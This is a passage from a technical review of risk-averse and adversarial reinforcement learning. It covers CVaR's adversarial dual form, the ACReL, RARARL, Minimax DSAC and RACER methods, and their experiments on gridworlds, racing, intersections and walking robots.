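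Suppose the agent is standing beside lava, has a 2.5% chance of slipping into it, and the adversary's budget is 25. The adversary can raise that chance to 62.5%, which lowers the chance of not slipping from 97.5% to 37.5%, a factor of 0.385. If the agent then doesn't slip, the budget is divided by this factor and grows to 25/0.385 = 65. The adversary cannot count on such gains, because they come only when its attack fails.

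Both players maximise an ordinary expected return, so standard algorithms can train them and neither needs a distributional critic. The agent becomes risk-averse only because its opponent makes bad outcomes more likely. Godbout and colleagues state that at a saddle point the agent's policy has the best possible CVaR at level 1/η, where η is the opponent's budget. They also state that at an approximate saddle point, where neither player can do better than the saddle-point value by more than ε, the agent's CVaR is within ε of the best. To optimise the worst 4% of episodes, a designer would set the budget to 25.

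The result assumes that the environment is random and that the trainer can read and change its transition probabilities, which in practice requires a simulator. It also assumes that the networks can represent the optimal policies. The proof that training converges further assumes that rewards and transitions are smooth and convex, and Godbout and colleagues concede that convexity is restrictive. They consider only agents that act on the current state alone, although the best policy for CVaR may depend on the past.

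The paper overlooks that the equality also requires a policy that does not randomise. The adversary moves after the agent has acted, so it cannot reweight the agent's own random choices. If the agent tosses a fair coin between a certain 0 and a certain 10, its CVaR at level 0.5 is 0, but the adversary cannot change either outcome, so the expected return stays at 5. The experiments trained both players with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and included a bonus for randomness, so the theorem does not cover those agents.

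### The lava gridworld

Godbout and colleagues tested ACReL on a small grid in which the agent must walk around a patch of lava to reach a goal. The reward is −0.035 for each step, 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, which ends the episode. Episodes last at most 40 steps. One move in ten is random, so the shortest path, which runs beside the lava, is also the most dangerous. They trained agents for α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01, with budgets of 1, 25 and 100. Each configuration had ten random seeds and 5 million steps. For comparison, they trained IQN agents at the same CVaR levels and computed supposedly exact solutions with Chow and colleagues' algorithm.

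As α fell, the computed paths moved away from the lava, and so did the paths of the trained ACReL and IQN agents. At α = 1 and α = 0.01, both methods were slightly too cautious. At α = 0.04, ACReL came closer to the computed path than IQN did. This comparison uses the agents' routes, which are weaker evidence than measured CVaRs would be.

The adversary was most active at the start, where the agent is close to the lava. When the agent was far from both the lava and the goal, the adversary reduced random moves below their natural rate. This let it recover some budget for the final approach, where the path runs near the lava again.

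Training was unstable for both methods. The number of failed runs out of ten was:

| | α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A run counts as failed if the agent learned to stand against a wall until time ran out, for a return of −1.4. The count excludes agents that learned to walk straight into the lava, which returns −1.07. At α = 1 the adversary has no power, so ACReL's two failures there must have another cause. Godbout and colleagues attribute them to exploration, because the agent sees only its coordinates and has to find the goal by chance. Since the methods also differ at α = 1, some of ACReL's advantage may come from PPO. The large gap at α = 0.01 is more interesting, because an agent trained directly on its worst 1% of returns may learn little from its successes,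 while ACReL's agent learns from every episode it plays. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from ten seeds on one small grid.

### An error in the exact solutions

Chow and colleagues' algorithm uses *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end of the episode and finds the best action for each state and each remaining risk level. They claimed that it finds the best policy, apart from the error caused by using a finite grid of risk levels, and many later papers built on it. Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the algorithm can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is.

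In their example, the agent first lands in one of two states with equal probability. State 2 returns 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The objective is CVaR at level 0.5. If the agent takes the certain 0, every episode in the worst half returns 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

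The error comes from the order of moves. CVaR assumes an opponent that knows the agent's policy. If the agent will take the certain 0, the opponent makes state 1 certain. If the agent will gamble, the opponent gives state 1 a probability of 0.4 and makes the loss certain. The algorithm instead has the opponent fix the probability of state 1 before the agent responds. The opponent's best choice is then 0.6, at which both actions in state 1 are worth 0 and the total is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Swapping the order is sure to leave the value unchanged only if the game has a saddle point, and with deterministic policies this one has none.

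The example is also a problem for ACReL. If the agent may randomise, ACReL's game does have a saddle point here, at which the agent gambles 10% of the time and the value is 4. But that policy's true CVaR is −1.4, worse than never gambling. The equilibrium value overstates the agent's safety because the adversary cannot reweight the agent's random choice of whether to gamble.

Hau and colleagues list at least five later papers whose optimality claims fail for the same reason, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The error does not affect the dual form, the budget theorem, the evaluation of a policy chosen in advance, or methods that track the reward collected so far, such as Moghimi and Ku's. However, the flawed algorithm produced the "optimal" paths in the lava experiment. They may still be optimal, but the algorithm cannot guarantee it.

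*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, by two of the researchers behind ACReL, found that the computed value is never below the policy's true CVaR, so a designer who relies on it may overestimate safety. In the paper's example of incompatible optimal actions, agents that start at risk levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a running level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. This is a reason to train a separate policy for each risk level.

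### Other risk scores have other opponents

Changing the limit on the opponent changes the risk score. If the limit is on the average squared distance of the weights from 1, known as the χ² divergence, the lowest mean is

mean − λ × standard deviation, where λ² is the limit.

The opponent's best weight for an outcome z is then 1 − λ(z − m)/σ, where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation. At the crossing with a 10% crash rate, λ = 0.1 gives a crash a weight of 1.3, which raises the imagined crash rate to 13%. CVaR at level 0.1 gives a crash a weight of 10, which raises the imagined rate to 100%.

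The formula stops being exact when it gives a good outcome a negative weight. For the earlier lottery ticket, which pays 100 with a probability of 1 in 200, this happens once λ passes 0.07. A bigger prize then lowers the score, which is the failure of monotonicity described earlier. Because probabilities can't be negative, the score is also lower than an opponent of this kind could make it.

Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, used this equivalence to justify penalising the standard deviation estimated by quantile critics. Their formula mistakenly sets the penalty equal to the limit instead of its square root, but this does not affect the experiments because they tuned the penalty by hand. They trained simulated hoppers, walkers and half-cheetahs at normal mass and tested them at between half and twice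 that mass. On each robot, at least one penalty kept more of the return than soft actor-critic did, and on the hopper and walker the penalty also raised average performance. Too large a penalty lowered the half-cheetah's average. The best penalties were about 5 for the hopper and 2 for the walker, but the proof of equality only covers penalties no larger than 1. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does, and Clavier and colleagues describe it as a heuristic.

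Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, found that a simple distributional critic implicitly includes an opponent. For each state and action, the critic stores two returns, a low one with probability α and a high one with probability 1 − α. Each update collects the discounted returns that can follow, sorts them, and sets the low value to the mean of the worst fraction α and the high value to the mean of the rest. For any deterministic policy, the two values are the worst-case and best-case expected returns in a larger problem that splits every state into an unlucky and a lucky copy. An opponent chooses how the copies connect, while the average transition probabilities stay the same.

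Two numbers cannot represent the whole distribution, so the low value can be above the true CVaR but never below it. In Achab and Neu's two-state example, one policy's return from the first state is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3. At α = 0.5, the low value is 1.5, which is the true CVaR. At α = 0.25, it would be 1.4, above the true CVaR of 1.25. The opponent in the split problem is therefore weaker than the one in the dual form.

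Achab and Neu also derived updates that find the safest or riskiest policy, but only where every action has the same expected return. In practice, this means solving the ordinary problem first and then using risk to break ties. In the two-state example, the procedures found the right policies within 20 rounds. This version is unlikely to make a robot robust, but it shows that even a crude distributional critic contains a worst-case calculation.

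### What reweighting cannot reach

The weights multiply probabilities, so they cannot affect events that have zero probability. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* notes this limit on the opponent, and ACReL's adversary is likewise confined to next states that were already reachable. In a simulator with no randomness, a deterministic policy has the same CVaR at every level. An adversary that applies forces, as in Pinto and colleagues' method, can still knock the robot over there.

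Risk aversion also has little effect on very rare events. At α = 0.1, an accident with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is weighted as if its probability were 1 in 10,000. The critic can give the accident weight only if it occurs during training, and there is about a 90% chance that it never occurs in 10,000 episodes.

Lasting changes are also a problem because the budget covers the whole episode. Suppose a wet floor doubles a robot's chance of slipping at each step from 10% to 20%. An episode with 12 slips in 40 steps then becomes about 150 times as likely, so the guarantee covers this change only if α is below 0.007. A moderate budget easily covers a single unlucky slip. Dynamic CVaR suits lasting changes better because its opponent can interfere at every step, but the agent then also prepares for the worst at every step.

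Risk-averse policies can do well even under conditions the theory doesn't cover. Chow and colleagues planned routes across a grid with 80 obstacles, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of 400 runs, while a policy trained on CVaR at level 0.11 failed in 5, though its successful routes had about 4% higher cost. A moved obstacle can cause a collision in a cell where none was possible before, which no reweighting of the original map could produce. The CVaR policy probably succeeded because it kept away from the obstacles, which helped wherever they moved. Clavier and colleagues' heavier robots are similar, because a new mass produces motions that the original simulator would never generate from the same state and action.

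This kind of protection depends on the new danger resembling one seen in training. Keeping well clear of known obstacles helps if they shift by one cell, but it would not help against a car that pulls out of a side road if no car did so in training. To prepare the agent for that, the simulator needs a second player that can act.

### Adding a real adversary

When a real adversary minimises the same CVaR that the protagonist maximises, the dual form turns the game into

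max_μ min_ν CVaR_α(Z) = max_μ min_ν min_ξ E[ξZ].

The protagonist then plays an expected-return game against two opponents. The adversary ν takes actions in the simulator, and ξ controls the randomness that remains once both policies are fixed. A risk-seeking adversary chooses its attacks as if the outcomes it wants were up to 1/α times more likely than they are. At α = 0.1, it treats an attack that causes a crash one time in ten as certain to succeed.

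Combining the two opponents adds protection when they cover different dangers. Suppose an adversary pushes a walking robot's feet to imitate unknown friction, and the robot's sensors are noisy. Training on the expected return would average over the noise, including a misreading that causes a fall once in a thousand episodes. The CVaR term gives such falls more weight under each set of pushes. The adversary can also make the CVaR term more effective by causing accidents that would otherwise be too rare for the critic to learn. But the learned distribution then includes those accidents as often as the adversary causes them, so its worst tenth is no longer the worst tenth of ordinary episodes.

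If both opponents act on the same source of chance, the protagonist counts the same risk twice. Maximising CVaR at level α against an adversary that can only reweight probabilities, with budget η, is equivalent to maximising CVaR at level α/η with no adversary. This is because the two weights multiply, and their product can be as large as η/α. With α = 0.4 and η = 2, the level falls to 0.2, so the five returns at the start of this section would score −10 instead of −3.

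At the crossing, suppose gusts of wind cause a crash 2% of the time, and the adversary can make gusts five times as common:

| Training objective | Crash rate it assumes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return, no adversary | 2% | 105.6 |
| Mean return, with the adversary | 10% | 88 |
| CVaR at 0.1, no adversary | 20% | 66 |
| CVaR at 0.1, with the adversary | 100% | −110 |

If the car could stay put for a return of 0, it would cross under any of the first three objectives and stay put under the last. If the adversary and the risk term both stand for the same doubt about how common gusts are, the fifty-fold increase is unjustified and makes the car useless. If the adversary stands for something else, such as worn tyres, the designer may want protection against worn tyres and bad luck together. The numbers are the same in both cases, so judging whether the caution is excessive requires knowing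 why the designer included each opponent.

The adversary's random choices also cause double counting, though less visibly. An adversary that mixes its attacks widens the protagonist's return distribution, and the risk term penalises the protagonist for that spread, even though the adversary already chose the mixture to do the most harm. Some designers may want this, since the protagonist will not know which attack is coming. Those who do not can remove part of the effect by averaging the scores of the adversary's separate actions, as Ren and colleagues do.

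For adversaries that only reweight probabilities, the double counting is easy to correct. A designer who wants overall protection at level 0.1 and gives the adversary a budget of 5 should set the protagonist's level to 0.5, because 0.5/5 = 0.1. This correction isn't available for adversaries that apply forces. Godbout and colleagues point out that nobody can translate the maximum force in Pinto and colleagues' method into a particular CVaR level, so a designer who combines forces with a risk term has to tune the strength of both by experiment.

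## Two training procedures in full: RARARL and Minimax DSAC

Two early methods, both for simulated driving, turned these ideas into complete training procedures. Pan and colleagues presented RARARL (risk-averse robust adversarial reinforcement learning) at the robotics conference ICRA in 2019, and Ren and colleagues followed with Minimax DSAC in 2020. In both, the protagonist scores an action by its mean value minus a penalty weighted by λ = 0.1. The adversary has the opposite incentive, with the same weight. The penalties measure different things, and the procedures otherwise have little in common.

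### RARARL: two drivers for one car

The adversary in RARARL is a second driver that regularly takes over the protagonist's own car. Pan and colleagues used a speedway track in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. Both players see the last four camera images and choose among nine actions, which combine steering left, straight or right with accelerating, coasting or braking. While the car is moving and undamaged, each step gives the protagonist

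r = 0.025 v (cos ψ − |sin ψ| − 2p/w),

where v is the speed, ψ the angle between the car's motion and the road, p the distance from the centre of the road and w its width. A step in which the car is stuck or damaged gives −2.5 instead. The adversary receives −r. The reward is deliberately lopsided, so that good driving earns a little and a crash costs a lot.

The players take turns, with the adversary taking one step after every ten by the protagonist. Pan and colleagues reasoned that a single risky action may not endanger the car, so the adversary needs its own turns to cause an accident.

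Each player has its own value network. Three convolutional layers and a dense layer of 512 units process the images, and the network then splits into ten *heads*, each a single layer that outputs a value for each of the nine actions. Each head adds only about 4,600 weights, compared with 1.6 million in the dense layer they share. But all ten use the same 512 features, so they may output similar values for an unfamiliar image where ten separate networks would not.

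At the start of an episode, each player draws one head at random and keeps it until the end. The players then score their actions as follows:

- Protagonist: value from the drawn head − 0.1 × variance of the ten heads' values
- Adversary: value from the drawn head + 0.1 × variance of the ten heads' values

The adversary's heads predict its own return, so a high value is good for the adversary. Neither network takes the other player's action as an input, so each player treats the other as part of the environment.

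### The RARARL training loop

Pan and colleagues' pseudocode and settings amount to this loop:

1. For the first 550,000 steps, only the protagonist drives. After that, the adversary takes one step after every ten.
2. The player whose turn it is takes the action with the highest score, or a random action with probability ε. This probability falls steadily from 1 to 0.02 between steps 10,000 and 500,000.
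3. The player stores the step in its own replay buffer, which holds 100,000 steps.
4. Every fourth step, each player updates its heads on a batch of 32 steps from its own buffer, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. A random mask decides which heads learn from which steps.
5. When the episode ends, the simulator resets and both players draw new heads.

The protagonist trains alone for a long period first because it earned no reward when the adversary joined too early. The pseudocode updates both players from the beginning, so an implementation has to skip the adversary's updates until its buffer contains some data.

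The learning target has to allow for the other player's turns. If n adversary steps follow the protagonist's action, the target is

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿrₙ + γⁿ⁺¹ max_a Q(s′, a),

where r₀ is the reward for the protagonist's own step, r₁ to rₙ are the rewards during the adversary's turn, and s′ is the state in which the protagonist next acts. A copy of the network, refreshed every 1,000 steps, supplies Q. The adversary's target has the same form, with the signs of the rewards reversed and the protagonist's ten steps in the middle.

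Pan and colleagues' formula assumes that the adversary moves after every protagonist step. On their ten-to-one schedule, it moves only after the last step in each group of ten. The other nine steps should use the ordinary target, r₀ + γ max_a Q(s′, a).

These longer targets also contain old behaviour, because every adversary target includes ten stored moves by the protagonist. The adversary acts only once in eleven steps, so its full buffer covers 1.1 million steps of driving, and it may be learning to attack a protagonist that has since improved. This is less of a problem for the protagonist, since its buffer covers 110,000 steps and only one in ten of its targets includes an adversary move.

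The mask is harder to reconstruct. It contains random whole numbers from a Poisson distribution with mean 0.03, and a head ignores any step for which its number is 0. The text describes a separate number for every step and head, but the pseudocode draws only one per head. About six of the ten heads would learn from each batch under the first version, compared with an average of 0.3 heads under the second. Pan and colleagues say they updated five heads at a time, so the first version is probably closer to what they ran.

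### Where RARARL's risk terms act

The learning targets contain no variance term. At test time the protagonist takes the action with the highest average value across the ten heads, with no variance penalty. The risk terms therefore affect only which actions the players try during training. The trained protagonist is not risk-averse, because it treats two actions with the same average value as equally good however much the heads disagree about them. It may still have learned something useful because the risk terms changed the situations in which it practised.

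The penalty is also small. If the heads' values for an action have a standard deviation of σ, the penalty is 0.1σ², while the value from the randomly drawn head typically differs from the average by σ. The penalty is larger only when σ exceeds 10, which is four times the reward lost on a crash step. Within a single episode, the random choice of head will usually matter more than the penalty. Over many episodes, the penalty's effect could still add up because it always pushes in the same direction.

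For the adversary, the bonus may have mattered more as a way to explore, and it could have produced a better adversary just by making it try more attacks. The probability of random actions reaches its minimum at step 500,000, and the adversary first acts after step 550,000. If both players use the same schedule, as the pseudocode suggests, the adversary never has a period of mostly random exploration and has to discover attacks through the random choice of head and the bonus for disagreement. Pan and colleagues call the variance term a "variance guided exploration term" when they describe their experiments.

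### Results on the speedway

Pan and colleagues trained six kinds of driver. One used DQN, the standard deep-network version of Q-learning, with a single set of values. The other five used ten heads. They tested each driver without disturbance, with one random action after every ten of its own, and with one action by a trained adversary after every ten. The table gives the average catastrophe reward per episode, where the best possible score is 0.

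| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten heads | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten heads, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten heads, random actions, risk-averse protagonist | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary, no risk terms | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Full RARARL | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each step in which the car is stuck or damaged has a reward of −2.5, so DQN's −4.0 corresponds to 1.6 such steps per episode, and RARARL's −0.1 to one such step every 25 episodes. A car that drove very slowly could also score well on this measure, so Pan and colleagues plotted rewards for progress too. They concluded from the plots that the risk terms made the driver more robust to both kinds of disturbance.

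Against the trained adversary, adding both risk terms improved the score from −1.0 to −0.1. It is unclear which term was responsible, because none of the drivers trained against an adversary had a risk term for just one player. Among the drivers trained with random actions, making the protagonist risk-averse improved the same score only from −2.1 to −2.0. This suggests that the adversary's term was the important one, or that the two terms help only when used together.

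The test adversary may also have given RARARL an advantage. Pan and colleagues do not say how they trained it, but an earlier version of the paper calls it "our trained adversarial agent". If it was RARARL's own training partner, RARARL had practised against it and the other drivers had not. Wu and colleagues and *UACER* later avoided this by freezing each trained protagonist and then training an adversary against it.

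The column for random actions is better evidence of generalisation. RARARL trained with a learned adversary, yet it scored −0.1 there, against −0.4 and −1.0 for the two drivers that trained with random actions. The table does not report the spread or the number of training runs, so these gaps could partly reflect a lucky run. It also describes the scores as the "average best" per episode without defining "best". If it means the best point on each training curve, the scores would favour methods whose results fluctuate a lot.

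Random actions make a weak opponent because a crash on this track takes many steps in one direction, and random steps tend to cancel out. In a sequence of images from the experiment, a trained adversary keeps steering a DQN driver to the right until it hits the wall.

Pan and colleagues' first version, an extended abstract from 2018, set the weight λ to 0.1 for the protagonist and 1 for the adversary. The 2019 version uses 0.1 for both players, but the game is still not exactly zero-sum because they have separate ensembles. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two settings.

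### Minimax DSAC: one critic for both players

RARARL must compute a value for every possible action, so it works only with a short list of actions. Ren and colleagues wanted continuous control, such as choosing any acceleration within a range. They also objected that existing methods require the designer to divide the range of values into intervals in advance, which is true of critics like C51 but not of RARARL, whose heads output ordinary values.

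Minimax DSAC replaces the two sets of heads with one Gaussian critic. It takes the state s, the protagonist's action a and the adversary's action b, and outputs the mean Q and the standard deviation σ of the protagonist's return. Both players use the same score,

Q(s, a, b) − λσ(s, a, b), with λ = 0.1.

The protagonist's policy μ learns to raise this objective, and the adversary's policy ν learns to lower it. Since both policies are trained on the same Q and σ, the game is zero-sum except for the protagonist's entropy bonus.

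Each round of training goes as follows:

1. In state s, sample a from μ and b from ν, apply both, and store s, a, b, the reward r and the next state s′ in a single replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch of 256 stored steps and apply the Gaussian critic update described earlier, with the target y = r + γ(z − η log μ(a′|s′)). If a step ended the episode, its target is just r.
3. Update the protagonist's policy by gradient ascent on the score plus its entropy bonus.
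4. Update the adversary's policy by gradient descent on the score.
5. Adjust η, the weight of the entropy bonus, to keep the protagonist's randomness near its chosen level, and move each target network 0.1% of the way towards its current network.

Steps 3 and 4 need the slope of the score with respect to each policy's parameters. To obtain it, write the protagonist's action as a = f(ξ; s), where ξ is random noise from a fixed distribution and f is the policy network with parameters φ. Write the adversary's action in the same way as b = h(ζ; s), with parameters ω. The two gradients are then averages over the batch of

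(∂Q/∂a − λ ∂σ/∂a − η ∂log μ/∂a) × ∂f/∂φ − η ∂log μ/∂φ for the protagonist, and

(∂Q/∂b − λ ∂σ/∂b) × ∂h/∂ω for the adversary.

Suppose that in some state, one more unit of acceleration by the protagonist would raise Q by 3 and σ by 10. Without the entropy bonus, the score rises by 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2, so the protagonist learns to accelerate, though less strongly than a risk-neutral one would. If one more unit of acceleration by an adversarial car lowers Q by 5 and raises σ by 10, the score falls by 6, so the adversary learns to accelerate slightly faster than it would without the risk term.

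In Minimax DSAC, both players learn in every round, with no solo period like the one in RARARL. The adversary has no entropy bonus, so nothing in its objective stops it from settling on a single attack. The protagonist could then learn to counter that attack without becoming robust to others.

The critic and both policies are networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The discount factor is 0.99. The learning rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 for the critic, and from 0.00005 to 0.000005 for the policies. Ren and colleagues ran four learning processes and three data-collecting processes in parallel. They list a maximum buffer size of 500, which would hold fewer than two batches, so the figure is probably a misprint or given in larger units.

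### How clipping limits the risk term

Ren and colleagues clip each target to within 20 of Q, so σ cannot settle above 20. The largest possible penalty is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, in a task where a pass and a crash differ by 220 points. The car loses the same 2 points by waiting two time steps, or by raising its chance of a crash by just under one percentage point. The mean return already gives the protagonist a much stronger reason to avoid crashes, so the risk terms may have contributed very little to the results.

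The clipping formula can also distort the mean. Suppose a single step decides between a pass and a crash, with a 10% chance of a crash and a correct mean of 88. If the critic clips the whole target, as the formula states, a crash pulls the mean down only as much as an error of 20 would. The updates from crashes and passes then balance at a mean of about 108, as if a crash were only 22 points worse than a pass instead of 220. The distortion is smaller if the danger becomes apparent gradually over many steps. Implementations should still clip the target only when updating σ, as the original single-agent DSAC does.

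### Results at the intersection

The task is a crossing without traffic lights, with one lane in each direction. The protagonist drives straight across while the adversary controls two cars that approach from the left and the right. All three cars follow fixed paths, so each player controls only acceleration. The six state variables are each car's speed and distance from the centre of the crossing. The rewards for passing and colliding are the same as in the earlier crossing example, and the protagonist loses 1 point at every time step. The adversary receives the negative of the protagonist's reward.

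Ren and colleagues compared Minimax DSAC with ordinary DSAC, which they trained with two other cars moving at random. Over ten training runs, Minimax DSAC's return was lower on average and fluctuated more. They attribute this to its protagonist learning to slow down or stop for hostile cars, which loses a point per time step. The two methods faced different traffic during training, so the lower return doesn't show that Minimax DSAC drives worse.

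For the tests, they replaced the adversary with three kinds of simple traffic. In the aggressive mode, both other cars choose accelerations between 1 and 2 m/s². In the conservative mode, both choose between −2 and −1 m/s². In the mode called random, one car speeds up and the other slows down. Minimax DSAC had a higher average return than DSAC in all three modes, with p below 0.001 in each. Ren and colleagues also show one crossing per method and mode:

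| Traffic | Minimax DSAC | DSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Crosses in 8.5 s | Collides after 2.3 s |
| Conservative | Crosses in 7.4 s | Crosses in 7.6 s |
| Random | Crosses in 6.1 s | Crosses in 8.9 s |

The protagonist waited for the aggressive cars to pass, but in the random mode it crossed almost three seconds sooner than DSAC did, so it had not simply become more cautious. These crossings are single examples, and the returns come from only 20 episodes per mode. A driver that crashed in 14% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 20 without an accident. The low p-values show that the difference is unlikely to come from luck in the test episodes. They don't show that the difference is large (it was minor in the conservative mode) or that a new training run would give the same result.

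The comparison with DSAC also cannot separate the effect of the adversary from that of the risk term, because DSAC has neither. The adversary seems more likely to have helped, given the two-point limit on the penalty. The test traffic is varied but not worst-case, because the other cars choose their accelerations without regard to the protagonist. The results support the claim that Minimax DSAC copes better with these three kinds of unfamiliar traffic, but an adversary trained against the finished policy might still have found a way to cause a collision.

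### The two methods side by side

| | RARARL | Minimax DSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Variance across ten heads | Standard deviation of the predicted return |
| Main kind of uncertainty | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Critic | One network per player, covering only that player's actions | One network covering both players' actions |
| Actions | Nine fixed choices | Any acceleration in a range |
| Adversary's power | Takes over the car one step in eleven | Drives two other cars at every step |
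| Order of learning | Protagonist alone for 550,000 steps, then both | Both from the start |
| Risk term in the finished policy | None | Built in during training |
| Networks, without target copies | Two | Three |

The biggest practical difference between the two is the action space. RARARL's nine actions are enough to steer a car around a track. But for a walking robot with six motors and five levels of force per motor, every head would need 15,625 outputs, one for each combination. For the same robot, Minimax DSAC needs only twelve outputs, six for the average force on each motor and six for the randomness.

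RARARL's ensemble adds little to the size of the network, but each player needs its own image-processing layers, and the players cannot learn from each other's data. Minimax DSAC's critic learns from every step for both players, but it models the return as a Gaussian, which cannot represent a return that is either about 100 or about −115. For a continuous control task today, Minimax DSAC is probably the better starting point, with the clipping corrected and a solo period taken from RARARL. It would also be sensible to compare λσ with typical differences in Q before attributing any effect to the risk term.

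### Successors

Later researchers have mostly changed these methods rather than rerun them. RA3-Q, a trading method, is the closest descendant of RARARL. Gao and colleagues, who developed it, pointed out that RARARL has no convergence guarantee, and RA3-Q doesn't have one either. In RARARL, the risk terms affect only the choice of actions during training. RA3-Q corrects this and uses the kind of exponential update described earlier for RAM-Q, so its learned values also reflect each player's attitude to risk.

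RA3-Q's tables cover both players' actions, and the protagonist's learning target uses the highest next value over both actions. This wrongly assumes that the adversary will choose the action that is best for the protagonist. Minimax DSAC avoids the error by sampling the adversary's next action from the adversary's policy, and anyone implementing RA3-Q should probably do something similar.

*UACER* reverses the sign of RARARL's penalty. Each player has five separate critics and adds their standard deviation to their mean, both when choosing actions and in the learning target. The weight on the standard deviation starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19 by the end of training. The paper compares this with three pessimistic versions: subtracting the standard deviation with a falling weight, subtracting it with a rising weight, and using the lowest of the five values. The optimistic version did best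 on all four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. Performance stopped improving beyond about five critics.

This fits the earlier concern that a protagonist penalised for disagreement will avoid what it most needs to practise. But it doesn't refute RARARL, because *UACER* didn't test RARARL's combination of a pessimistic protagonist and an optimistic adversary. Both players in *UACER* use the same formula, so the pessimistic versions seem to make the adversary pessimistic too.

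Wu and colleagues measure risk directly from the robot's state instead of with the ensemble. Their risk function rises when, for example, the robot's torso drops too low, and their adversary eases off when the robot is already in danger. *UACER* and Wu and colleagues both discuss RARARL as a predecessor, but neither tests against it.

*Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that RARARL and its predecessor RARL require the designer to define and tune more reward functions, and to optimise more of the adversary's parameters, than its own method does. That method describes the adversary with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what may happen over time, and looks for disturbances that break the rules. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists RARARL among the defences and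 repeats the original finding of fewer crashes in TORCS, but adds no new test.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent study of intersections with a much more informative evaluation. It trained a car to turn left, turn right and go straight at a crossing without traffic lights. The other cars follow traffic rules, and there is no adversary. A separate critic predicts the future cost of dangerous situations, and the program corrects any action whose predicted cost is too high. The researchers trained each method five times and tested it in 500 episodes per task.

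They also report how often the car collided and how often it "froze", meaning that it neither crashed nor reached its goal within 25 seconds. These two rates distinguish safe driving from waiting, which an average return cannot do. Soft actor-critic collided in 15.2% of episodes on average. Adding the safety critic and the corrections reduced this to 7.6%. Also changing how the network processes the surrounding cars reduced it to 1.6%. The car froze in 1.5%, 1.7% and 0.5% of episodes respectively, so the safer versions did not avoid collisions just by waiting.

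No independent replication of RARARL or Minimax DSAC seems to have appeared by late 2026. Leng and colleagues did not test Minimax DSAC, so their study is not a replication of it. The evidence for both methods still comes mainly from one racetrack and one crossing.

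## Weakening or varying the adversary when it does too much damage

A weaker attack is sometimes more useful in training than the strongest one. Pan and colleagues had to let RARARL's protagonist train without the adversary first, because it earned no reward otherwise. Researchers working on walking robots, drones and cars have since had the same problem. Most weaken the adversary, either on a schedule or in particular states. This conflicts with the argument for a risk-seeking adversary.

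### What the failure looks like

An adversary trained only to minimize the protagonist's return soon learns to knock a walking robot over. The robot then lies on the ground, where its actions make little difference, and the replay buffer fills with such steps. Wu and colleagues plotted 50,000 randomly chosen training steps from RARL on Walker-Run, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running. The steps were skewed towards a low torso, poor posture and almost no forward speed. A protagonist trained this way gets little experience of running well and so learns little about how to do it.

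Attacks can also distort the value estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which many of these methods use, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets to avoid overestimating values. Attacks make the two critics disagree more, which makes the targets too pessimistic. For example, if an action is worth 50 and the critics estimate 30 and 70, the target uses 30.

Adversarial training can make a protagonist too cautious. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), drones trained against attacks that grew stronger in stages. Stages four or eight times as large as the standard ones made the value function overly conservative, and the drones earned less reward under an unfamiliar attack that fed them false data.

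Some protagonists stop learning altogether when the adversary is too strong. This happens most easily when rewards are sparse, because the adversary only needs to keep the protagonist away from the few states that give a reward. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) warns that an unconstrained adversary may drift towards physically impossible winds or towards no wind at all. In either case, the protagonist's attempts all end in much the same way, so it can't learn which actions work better.

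### RACER: easing off when the protagonist is in danger

RACER, which Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, changes the adversary's reward to

r_adversary = −(r + R(s)), where R(s) = w₁R₁(s) + w₂R₂(s) + …

Here r is the protagonist's reward, and each Rᵢ measures how far one feature of the robot's state has passed a threshold the designers chose. For the walker, the three terms are max(0, 1.2 − torso height), max(0, 1 − uprightness) and max(0, speed − 2). The program learns the nonnegative weights wᵢ along with the policies.

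With all the weights set to 1 for illustration, a fallen walker with a torso height of 0.3, an uprightness of 0.2 and no speed has R = 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. If the walker earns no reward, the adversary gets −1.7. A walker that shuffles along almost upright might have R = 0.05 and earn 0.2, which gives the adversary −0.25. This adversary therefore scores higher when the walker shuffles, whereas an ordinary adversary would score higher when it falls. It can also raise its score by pushing a leaning walker back upright.

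The game is no longer zero-sum, because the two rewards add up to −R(s). The risk term also has the opposite sign from the one an exact opponent would have. If the protagonist's reward were r − R(s), so that it tried to avoid risky states, its exact opponent would receive −r + R(s) and seek them out.

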